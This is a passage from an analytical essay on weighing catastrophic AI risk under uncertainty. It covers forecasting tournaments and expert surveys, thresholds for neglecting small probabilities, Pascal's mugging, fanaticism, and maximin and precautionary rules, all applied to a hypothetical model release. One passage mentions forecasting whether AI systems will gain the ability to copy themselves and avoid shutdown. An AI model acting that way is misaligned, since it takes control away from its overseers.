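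Participants' accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with how dangerous they thought the coming century would be. The best short-range forecasters didn't share a view of extinction that a policymaker could adopt. On this point, the data support Narayanan and Kapoor.

The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress probably means that their 0.38% estimate should go up somewhat. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, or at 1% if AI that can cheaply replace human labour arrives by 2070. The experts who answered put it at 2%, or at 6% under the same condition. So even if superforecasters accepted the experts' view of the pace of progress, their estimate would still be well below the experts', because the two groups also disagree about what powerful AI would do.

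Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting AI milestones, since those questions resolve and forecasters can build up a record. A survey analysed by the research group Epoch AI suggests they are right. Its 421 respondents, mostly junior people in AI, forecast what would happen in 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so this record doesn't help to choose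 between the two views.

### Later estimates

Lohn's factor of 250 comes from a follow-up that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who all spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. At the start, the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) was 25% in the worried group and 0.10% among the sceptics. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

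The gap doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100. Their estimates for the next thousand years were surprisingly close, with the worried group giving a 40% chance and the sceptics 30% that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery. Much of the dispute was about how soon this would happen.

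The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 over nine months, and that superforecasters moved about twice as far. A later round, in May and June 2026, asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of people. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The same respondents' median estimate therefore differed fivefold depending on the assumed pace of progress over the next four years, which a single figure for "the risk from AI" would not show.

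The MIT survey of 272 experts in late 2025 produced much higher numbers than the XPT, whose medians for a catastrophe by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report an average probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030, falling to 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Much of the difference may come from the MIT survey's broader definition of a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages summarise expert beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies.

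Estimates from prominent individuals cover nearly the whole scale. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since revised) lists the AI researchers Yann LeCun at 0% and Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100%. It also gives the average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In March 2026, that forecast was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about three of those percentage points coming from AI.

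### Can governments do without the numbers?

Supporters of forecasting reply that everybody in this debate makes predictions, and that a percentage is clearer than a word. "Negligible" is also an estimate, and readers differ widely about what it means. Narayanan and Kapoor have implied a probability themselves. After Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, they commented that this was about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling optimistic. Their limit for optimism is therefore around 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700, and it has no more theory behind it than her estimate does.

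Another reply is that changes in a forecast can be useful even to a government that distrusts its level. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By late January the figure was 45%, and on February 11 it reached 70%, about two weeks before the invasion. Newspapers at the time were publishing confident articles on both sides of the question. A government could similarly use a series of AI forecasts to see that informed people were becoming more worried. The parallel is imperfect because the Ukraine question was settled within months, and forecasters could draw on earlier wars and troop movements.

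A reader named Englander raised a more damaging objection in a comment under the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Englander asked whether uncertainty also weakens that claim, since it is unclear how they could know what would increase a risk that nobody can estimate. Englander was happy to support policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought those policies should also help if the risk is high.

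The asymmetric burden of proof doesn't resolve this. It may entitle a developer to reject restrictions that haven't been justified, but it doesn't entitle anyone to claim that restrictions would do no good. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to argue the point about restrictions in a later essay. Any such argument would have to compare the risk with and without restrictions, which is a judgement about the probability of extinction even if it doesn't produce a percentage.

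Unreliable estimates can also support the same decision. In the institute's follow-up study, one sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying. When the XPT asked superforecasters and experts how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share. Disagreement by a factor of 250 is a good reason to doubt the estimates, but it changes a decision only if the break-even probability falls between them.

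### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", and to respond faster to new evidence. Monitoring sewage for new viruses would be one such policy, because it would be worth doing for natural epidemics even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon.

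The safety programme in the release example fails this test. Its only effect is to halve the chance of the accident, so if that chance is negligible, the programme costs $200 million and achieves nothing. It would also fail if it cost $2 million, or if the accident could kill a billion people. To pass, it would need at least $200 million of other benefits, perhaps from preventing fraud or system failures, and then it would pass even if the accident were ignored. The test therefore leads to the same choice of policies as a cost-benefit analysis that sets the probability of catastrophe to zero.

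Leaving out the estimate isn't quite the same as treating the risk as zero. Suppose two programmes each cost $200 million and prevent $250 million of fraud, but only one also halves the risk of a catastrophic AI accident. A regulator following Narayanan and Kapoor could choose that one, whereas a regulator who believed the risk was zero would have no preference. Narayanan and Kapoor would also let better evidence bring the catastrophe back into the calculation. Until then, the possible deaths can affect only a choice between programmes that are otherwise equal.

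The philosophical essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* asks whether people who dismiss AI risk are confident that it is negligible, or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably accept neither description, since they argue that governments can't justify acting on the risk. But when a regulator has one programme to approve or reject, following their view has the same result as ignoring the risk. They might reasonably accept this real drawback for drastic measures such as halting AI development, where a mistaken restriction would also do serious harm, but it is harder to accept for a $200 million precaution.

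Break-even analysis doesn't justify the programme by their standard. The probability could plausibly be as low as 1 in a million, so a reasonable person could reject even the claim that it is above the break-even point.

### What would settle the dispute

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others cover spending on computer research, the share of people in work or looking for it, and the use of nuclear weapons. The institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction from those who don't. If they do, policymakers would have some reason to prefer one group's estimates. If the correlation is still near zero, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim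 that nobody has shown skill at this kind of forecast will be harder to dispute.

Neither result is likely to bring the two sides together. Participants in the follow-up study searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Some of the XPT's organisers had doubts about the method before the tournament began. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments were badly matched to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find.

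Part of the disagreement is about what a government may force companies to do, not about forecasting, so no result in 2030 will settle it. Two officials could both put the probability of the accident at 1 in 1,000 and still disagree about whether a government may make a company spend $200 million because of an estimate that the government can't justify to the company.

Smaller AI accidents might change the evidence more than any forecasting tournament. In the 2026 panel, experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If several such events occurred, analysts would begin to have the record that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing. To use those events to estimate the chance of one that kills a million people, they would still need to know how quickly AI accidents become less frequent as their size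 increases, as astronomers do for asteroids.

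## Treating small probabilities as zero

Narayanan and Kapoor would leave an estimate out of policy because it is unreliable, whereas someone who adopts a threshold of neglect ignores a risk because its probability is small. Most governments behave as if they had such a threshold for some dangers. They don't worry much about extinction by alien invasion, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out on AI as Normal Technology, and hardly anybody thinks they should.

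The best argument for a threshold is that people can't consider every speculative disaster. Phillips-Robins takes an example from Posner. Some scientists suggested that a particle accelerator had a tiny chance of creating a "strangelet", an arrangement of quarks that could collapse the Earth into a hyperdense sphere. Posner puts the cost of extinction at a minimum of $600 trillion, so a one in a billion chance of it is an expected loss of $600,000, and many estimates of the cost are far higher. Without a threshold, a high enough cost would mean that regulators should have banned accelerators just because somebody raised the possibility, and anyone could dictate other decisions the same way by naming a large enough harm.

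### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because even a small chance of an infinite reward, eternity in heaven, is worth more than any finite reward. Bostrom (2009) gets a similar result with a finite reward in *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue named after a problem that Yudkowsky had described two years earlier.

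A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of that. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents, Pascal thinks it much less likely that he will pay, and refuses. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it. The expected gain is

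(1 / 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal is committed to maximising expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

Pascal arguably went wrong by giving every promise the same probability before hearing how large it was, though he had been more careful about money. If he had thought that the chance of payment fell a hundredfold each time the promise grew tenfold, no promise would have been large enough to tempt him. This is close to Phillips-Robins's answer that a claim should lose credibility as its payoff grows, and it doesn't need a threshold.

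It works less well for real catastrophes, because the person who warns of one doesn't choose its size. Human extinction would kill eight billion people no matter who warns of it. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who relies on plausible claims about humanity's long-term future instead of magic.

### Reasons for ignoring tiny chances

Pascal would have kept his wallet if he had treated probabilities below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities this way in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends the idea, calls it Nicolausian discounting. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) replies to Monton and to another philosopher, Nicholas Smith.

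Smith argues that a rule of rational choice must allow a margin of error, because nobody can calculate probabilities with unlimited precision. Everyone agrees that we may ignore an outcome with a probability of zero, so with a margin of error we may also ignore outcomes below some small probability ε. Wilkinson replies that this new rule needs its own margin of error, which would let us ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. Smith seems to prefer a cut-off that varies between decisions and, when there are finitely many outcomes, is lower than the probability of the least likely one. If the only outcomes in the release example are "accident" and "no accident", that cut-off wouldn't let the developer ignore the accident.

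Monton bases his argument on the fact that we only live once. Maximising expected value works well for someone who takes the same gamble many times, because the gains and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough to come out ahead by accepting the mugger's offer. Wilkinson finds this reasonable when people are choosing for themselves but less convincing in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of huge numbers of people. AI developers' choices are closer to the ethical case, since the public is exposed to every company's releases.

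Some people might want a threshold to avoid longtermism, the view that the far future matters most morally. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism, although it does protect us from Pascal's mugger.

None of this gives a regulator a threshold below which a probability can be treated as zero, and intuition is a poor guide to setting one. Wilkinson cites one experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and another in which many people thought that an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than a safe one. Someone with those intuitions would ignore the 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 that superforecasters gave in the XPT.

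### A legal precedent

American law allows regulators to treat some risks as zero. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983), the US Supreme Court voted 8–0 to uphold the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that buried nuclear waste would never leak. An appeals court had found the assumption arbitrary because it kept uncertainty about leaks from affecting the decision on any plant's licence.

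The Court noted that the Commission had summarised the main uncertainties, judged the probability of intrusion into the repository to be small, called the evidence that a suitable site could be found "tentative but favorable", and referred readers to more detailed staff studies. In the Court's view, this satisfied the Commission's duty to consider and disclose the environmental effects of its decisions. The justices only had to check that the Commission had considered the relevant factors and had a rational basis for its choice, not decide what they would have done.

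The case gives only limited support to thresholds. The Commission examined the risk and published its doubts before it wrote down a zero, and it didn't compare a probability with a cut-off. The Court also stressed that the zero was only for licensing individual plants. An AI regulator could cite the case for rounding down a risk that it had studied, but could hardly use it to justify skipping the study.

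### Splitting a risk and repeating it

Suppose a regulator ignores every risk below 1 in 20,000. The accident in the release example has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the regulator takes it seriously. An analyst then divides the accident into ten separate pathways, such as a pathogen the model helps design or an attack on the power grid, and gives each a probability of 1 in 100,000. Each is below the threshold, so the regulator ignores all ten, although the chance of a million deaths is still 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss is still $1 billion. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could divide up a risk this way on purpose.

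Splitting a risk by time has the same effect. The 1 in 10,000 chance, spread evenly over ten years, is about 1 in 100,000 per year, which is again below the threshold. In the extreme case, every possible outcome has a probability below the threshold, and nobody can ignore them all, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*.

A neglected risk also grows with repetition. If regulators allow a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe 100,000 times, and the risks are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

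1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

Small risks can add up quickly when they are repeated often, as in commercial aviation. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) puts the number of flights at about 100,000 a day and assumes about three serious accidents a year. If airlines ignored a fault because it had only a one in a million chance of bringing down any given flight, the fault would cause about 36 more crashes a year.

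The 63% figure assumes that the repetitions are independent. A probability of 1 in 100,000 might instead reflect ignorance about whether models of a certain kind can cause the accident. If they either always cause it or never do, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 no matter how many models developers release. AI risk is probably a mixture of randomness and ignorance, so the total probability would lie between 1 in 100,000 and 63%.

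*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2020) argues that a threshold below which risks are ignored either leads people to ignore risks they shouldn't, such as the certain death of one person, or is unusable by ordinary people with limited time and information. If a factory's emissions are certain to kill exactly one of a city's million residents, but nobody knows which one, each resident has a 1 in a million risk. A regulator who ignores risks of that size would ignore a certain death. The regulator could avoid this by adding up all the risks before applying the threshold, but would then have to estimate all the small probabilities that the threshold was supposed to let them ignore.

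Aven and Seif have defended the de minimis principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in ...". This is reasonable as advice about where an analyst should stop looking, because everyone has to stop somewhere. Stefánsson and Lundgren replied in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). A natural version of a knowledge threshold would let a regulator ignore a risk only if the regulator had good evidence that the risk was small. The developer in the release example has no such evidence.

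### A zero that evidence can't change

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be written as

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in a million chance that its model is capable of causing the accident. A test result with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises that chance to about 1 in 1,000, and a second, independent result of the same strength raises it to about 50%. If the developer had started at exactly zero, the chance would have stayed at zero after both results, because each result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, and zero times any number is zero.

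Defenders of thresholds can avoid this problem by keeping the estimate of 1 in a million in their records and treating it as zero only when they make a decision. New evidence can then raise the estimate above the threshold. But a developer that ignores the accident in all its decisions will see no reason to pay for the test that would produce this evidence.

### Two thresholds for one release

If the developer ignores all risks below 1 in 1,000, it treats its best guess of 1 in 10,000 as zero. It skips the programme and saves $200 million, leaving an expected loss of $1 billion. It would refuse to pay even $1 for the programme. If its threshold is 1 in a million, it includes the accident in its calculation, finds that halving the risk is worth $500 million, and pays for the programme. The evidence about the accident doesn't favour either threshold.

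The developer also doesn't know whether the risk is above or below a given threshold. The table applies both thresholds to four figures from the developer's plausible range. One is the mean, 1 in 920, calculated by assuming that the risk is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of the range.

| Probability of the accident | Threshold of 1 in 1,000 | Threshold of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
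| 1 in a million (bottom of the range) | Ignore it and skip the programme | Count it, but skip the programme as too expensive |
| 1 in 10,000 (best guess) | Ignore it and skip the programme | Count it and pay |
| 1 in 920 (mean) | Count it and pay | Count it and pay |
| 1 in 100 (top of the range) | Count it and pay | Count it and pay |

With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the developer ignores the accident if it uses its best guess and pays for the programme if it uses the mean, although both figures come from the same beliefs. On the same assumption about the range, there is a 25% chance that the true probability is above 1 in 1,000. In that case the probability averages about 1 in 256, and a developer that used its best guess would be ignoring an expected loss of about $39 billion. The reasoning behind the range could also be mistaken, which makes it even less certain that the risk is below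 the threshold.

Phillips-Robins thinks a sensible threshold would have to differ from one risk to another. A 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant might be acceptable even if a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen leaking from a laboratory is not. An agency would need to estimate the probabilities to set these thresholds, and Phillips-Robins argues that it might as well use those estimates in a cost-benefit analysis.

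### Discounting the tail

*Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* describes several ways to repair Nicolausian discounting. One is to ignore improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. Depending on the version, this can lead to circular preferences or violate dominance, the principle that an option is better if it does better in some circumstances and no worse in any others. For example, someone who ignores improbable AI accidents would be indifferent between two programmes that are identical except that one also prevents such an accident.

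A more promising fix is tail discounting. The decision-maker ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, sets aside the most extreme at each end, and takes the expected value of the rest. Beckstead and Thomas put an outcome in the bad tail if the chance of getting something at least that bad is below the threshold. They use the tails only to break ties.

This solves the splitting problem. All ten pathways in the release example end in a million deaths, so the chance of an outcome that bad is 1 in 10,000 however finely an analyst divides it. If p is the probability of the worst outcome and ε is the threshold, the outcome's weight in the calculation is

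weight = (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

as long as p is between ε and 1 − ε. With a threshold of 1 in 20,000, half of the accident's probability falls in the tail and half still counts, giving an expected loss of about $500 million. The safety programme would halve the accident's probability to 1 in 20,000, removing the half that counts. It is therefore worth $500 million, and the developer should pay for it.

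A second programme that halved the risk again, to 1 in 40,000, would count only as a tie-breaker, even though its expected benefit is $250 million. Near the threshold, a 1 in 19,999 chance of one death would be worse than a 1 in 20,001 chance that everybody dies. Beckstead and Thomas don't think such a view is tenable.

Tail discounting also doesn't stop tiny changes in probability from dominating a decision. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that most real choices involve small differences in probability, not small probabilities. A voter, for example, slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning. Likewise, if the risk of an AI catastrophe is 3%, that is well above any likely threshold, so someone who discounts tails would still count a policy's one-in-a-billion reduction in full.

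A stricter rule would ignore small differences as well, but Tarsney proves that this leads to preferences that go in a circle. Suppose one of 100,000 lottery tickets will be drawn. Somebody who ignores differences of 1 in 100,000 will accept a sure $1 in return for losing $100,001 if ticket 1 is drawn, and will accept the same deal for every other ticket. By the end they have collected $100,000 and are certain to lose $100,001. They preferred each step to the one before, but they would rather have accepted none of the deals.

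In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2022) proposes, roughly, that people may treat a risk as negligible if the outcome would be sufficiently abnormal, rather than if its probability is low enough. This avoids some of the difficulties with numerical cut-offs, but it isn't much help with AI, because forecasters who can't agree whether a catastrophe has a 1 in 100 or a 1 in a million chance are unlikely to agree on how abnormal it would be.

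### The price of every option

Beckstead and Thomas show that some of these difficulties affect every theory of choice under risk, with or without a threshold. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so refusing seems foolish. The person dies that night after making 50,000 trades, which left a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of living for 10^50,000 years.

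There are three ways to respond, and none is comfortable:

- A timid theory allows someone to refuse one of the trades. At some point, no increase in the reward, however large, can make up for a tiny decrease in its probability.
- A reckless theory recommends all the trades, so a person should give up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better.
- A non-transitive theory lets each ticket be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. This denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

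Timidity can come from discounting tails or from putting an upper limit on value. With such a limit, a person might prefer a coin toss between 10^10 years of happy life and an hour of misery to a coin toss between 10^80 years of happy life and an hour and one second of misery. The value of happy life is already near its limit at 10^10 years, so the extra years add almost nothing and the extra second of misery outweighs them. Kosonen (2022) shows in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that when value adds up across people, theories with a limit can also recommend options that are better for no one and worse for some.

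Recklessness also leads to paradoxes. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so the gamble is better than any of its possible prizes, and whoever won one would rather swap it for another go. Recklessness also implies preferring any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good.

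Wilkinson accepts a view close to recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. On this view, for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite good such that a chance of it at that probability is better than the smaller good for certain. In his main example, someone can either give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one life from malaria or fund research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. A fanatic funds the research, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

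Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive too, but thinks the alternatives are worse. Opponents of fanaticism have to refuse some very attractive trades, like the ones the devil offers. Their ranking of today's options can also depend on events those options don't affect. With a limit on value, for instance, saving a life today could matter less if the ancient Egyptians were happier than historians believe.

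Beckstead and Thomas don't choose between timidity and recklessness. Tarsney suggests that rationality may require neither fanatical preferences nor the opposite, and may let people leave some options unranked. That would ease the pressure on philosophers to choose, but a developer with a release date still has to decide. Cases like the devil's trades are a reason to doubt expected-value reasoning at probabilities like 1 in 10²¹, but they don't support treating every probability below 1 in 1,000 as zero. Someone who would refuse the devil's last trade could still pay for the safety programme.

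### Are the AI estimates tiny?

Price thinks the comparison with Pascal's mugging isn't really relevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". He grants that if tiny probabilities mattered, someone could justify prohibiting almost anything by claiming a big enough harm, and that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. Bostrom's mugger says he comes from the Seventh Dimension, whereas many of those worried about AI are leading scientists in the field.

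The reply applies to most of the prominent estimates for this century. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 38 trillion times the probability that Pascal gave the mugger. The sceptics' 0.12% in the follow-up study is just above a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

The reply doesn't apply to the superforecasters' median estimate of a 1 in a million chance of extinction by 2030, or to the lowest of their estimates for 2100. Price's argument that AI risk is unlike the mugging also assumes, without showing, that the published estimates are roughly right.

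Estimates for the whole century are also a poor guide to the probability for a single release. The developer's 1 in 10,000 is well below the XPT medians for 2100 but still a trillion times the mugger's figure. The programme would lower the developer's probability by 1 in 20,000. Safety engineers deal with probabilities this small, and the developer can weigh them without accepting fanaticism.

Price's reply is weakest when an argument depends on a tiny reduction in a large risk. Tarsney quotes a 2013 calculation by Bostrom in which reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than a billion billion lives. Someone could put the total risk at 3%, as the XPT's AI experts did for extinction, and still find that calculation fanatical. A rule that ignores total risks below a threshold wouldn't let them reject it, because 3% is far above the threshold.

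## Guarding against the worst plausible case

Ignoring risks below a threshold probability and calculating expected loss both require a single probability for the accident. A developer that doesn't trust any single figure could instead consider the whole plausible range, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, and choose the option that does best if the true probability is 1 in 100.

### Ellsberg's urns

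*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Two urns each hold 100 balls, which are red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the mix in urn B is unknown. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn wins $100. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on urn A.

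No single probability explains these choices. Someone who prefers a bet on red from A to a bet on red from B must think red from B has a chance below 50%. By the same reasoning, they must think black from B has a chance below 50%, but the two chances must add up to 100%. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that such a person has too little information to settle on one probability, and so considers a set of them and judges each bet by the least favourable. If the set for red runs from 25% to 75%, a bet on either colour from urn B is worth $25 at worst, while a bet on urn A is worth $50.

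The same attitude can seem reasonable when more is at stake than $100. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2019) describes a doctor with two patients who may need an invasive treatment. Every test on the first patient supports a two-thirds chance of disease, while the second patient's tests conflict and two-thirds is only the doctor's best guess. Standard theory requires the same recommendation for both, but it is hard to call a doctor irrational for being more careful with the second.

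The Dutch book argument doesn't rule out guarding against the worst plausible case either, since a cautious person can decline both sides of a bet. In Hill's example, someone who knows that an urn of 100 balls has at least 10 black and at least 20 white might pay up to $100,000 for a ticket worth $1 million if the next ball is black, and refuse to sell that ticket for less than $800,000. A bookmaker can't guarantee that someone who sets prices this way will lose money.

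### Choosing with a range

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is called maximin expected utility. If C is the set of probabilities and u measures how good each result is, the value of an option f is

value(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)]

and the decision-maker picks the option with the highest value. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet five conditions chooses as if they followed this rule with some set C. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that a mixture of two equally attractive bets is at least as good as either. For example, tossing a coin to choose between red and black in urn B gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The proof doesn't settle which probabilities belong in C.

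In the release example, the worst plausible probability is 1 in 100 with or without the safety programme. At that probability, the expected loss is $100 billion without the programme and $50.2 billion with it, including its price. A developer that follows maximin therefore buys the programme.

Judging every option by its worst case may seem too gloomy. A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which *Plausible Priors* lists beside maximin among models that use sets of probabilities, takes a weighted average of an option's worst and best expected results. The programme is worth $50 billion at the top of the range and $5 million at the bottom. If w is the weight on the worst estimate, the developer buys when

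w × $50 billion + (1 − w) × $5 million > $200 million

which is true once w passes about 0.4%. Only an extreme optimist would refuse.

A third rule, minimax regret, comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. It picks the choice with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best alternative would have achieved. If the developer buys the programme and the risk is at the bottom of the range, it is $195 million worse off than if it had not bought it. If it skips the programme and the risk is at the top, it is $49.8 billion worse off than if it had bought it, so the rule favours buying.

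The rules differ in how much they would let the developer spend:

| Rule | Highest price worth paying for the programme |
|---|---|
| Expected loss at the best guess, 1 in 10,000 | $500 million |
| Hurwicz, with 10% of the weight on the worst estimate | $5.0 billion |
| Expected loss at the mean, 1 in 920 | $5.4 billion |
| Minimax regret | $25 billion |
| Maximin | $50 billion |

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts maximin with a more demanding standard, on which one option beats another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. At $200 million, this standard doesn't require the developer to prefer either option, because skipping the programme is better if the probability is 1 in a million and buying it is better if the probability is 1 in 100.

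### Higher stakes, wider sets

Maximin with a fixed set of probabilities makes people equally cautious about small and large decisions. Someone who thinks urn B could contain any mix of colours would pay nothing for a bet on red, whether the prize was $1 or $1 billion. *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) proposes that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a decision-maker should have in a probability before relying on it.

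In his example, a regional governor must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The experts disagree somewhat, but the governor accepts "at most 1 in 100,000" as a fair summary of the chance that the fumes reach the fields, and approves the factory. The project falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. Pollen is exactly as likely to reach the neighbouring fields as the fumes were, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times larger. The governor is no longer comfortable relying on the estimate.

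Hill turns this into a bet on a ball drawn from an urn of a million. The governor knows that at most 10,000 are red, and his advisers estimate that at most ten are. He wins $10,000 if the ball is blue and loses $1 million if it is red. On average, he gains $9,989.90 if ten balls are red and loses $100 if 10,000 are. He could reasonably accept this bet based on his advisers' estimate but refuse the same bet with stakes a thousand times larger. If he values each dollar equally, neither expected value nor maximin with a fixed set of probabilities allows this, because multiplying every payoff by a thousand doesn't change whether either rule favors the bet.

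Hill's rule replaces the single set with a series of sets, each inside the next. A judgement that holds throughout a larger set is one the decision-maker is surer of. A function D picks the set according to the stakes, and the maximin version of the rule becomes

value(f) = min over p in D(f) of E_p[u(f)]

D represents how cautious the decision-maker is, much as a utility function represents what they want. Experts could therefore supply the sets, and officials could decide how much caution to apply.

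Suppose the developer is fairly confident that the accident has a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and very confident only that it lies in the full range. It would pay up to $5 billion for the programme if it used the narrower range, and up to $50 billion if it used the wider one. The wider range seems appropriate when a million people could die, but the rule doesn't specify how high the stakes must be before the developer switches to it. If the programme cost $10 billion, the developer would fund it under the wider range but not under the narrower one.

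### Precaution against catastrophes

The precautionary principle is the best-known form of worst-case reasoning in regulation. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses a version for catastrophes, in which officials judge each option by its worst outcome. This version is meant for Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, where people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them.

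Sunstein builds on three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls attached to maximin: probabilities are missing or extremely uncertain, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes one can hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner, who applied these conditions to environmental policy, added that the threat must be realistic. He illustrates the idea with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or being shot and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any probabilities, giving up the extra $50 seems wise.

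Regulators rarely face such an easy choice. Sunstein notes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He therefore treats the second condition as a matter of degree. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and the losses from caution aren't enormous. Officials can often judge these things roughly without probabilities. He thinks strong protective measures, including against AI, are reasonable where waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He was more sceptical in his earlier article *Maximin* (2020), where he called the rule a bad idea for regulation in general and warned that new technologies may offer "miracles", the opposite of worst cases.

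The safety programme fits Sunstein's conditions well because it costs little compared with the possible loss and still lets the developer release the model. A ban would fit them poorly if the model might cure diseases.

However, a developer that compared only the worst outcomes, ignoring probabilities, would wrongly skip the programme in the release example. The programme can't rule out the accident, so the worst outcome is a million deaths with or without it, and running the programme adds a $200 million bill.

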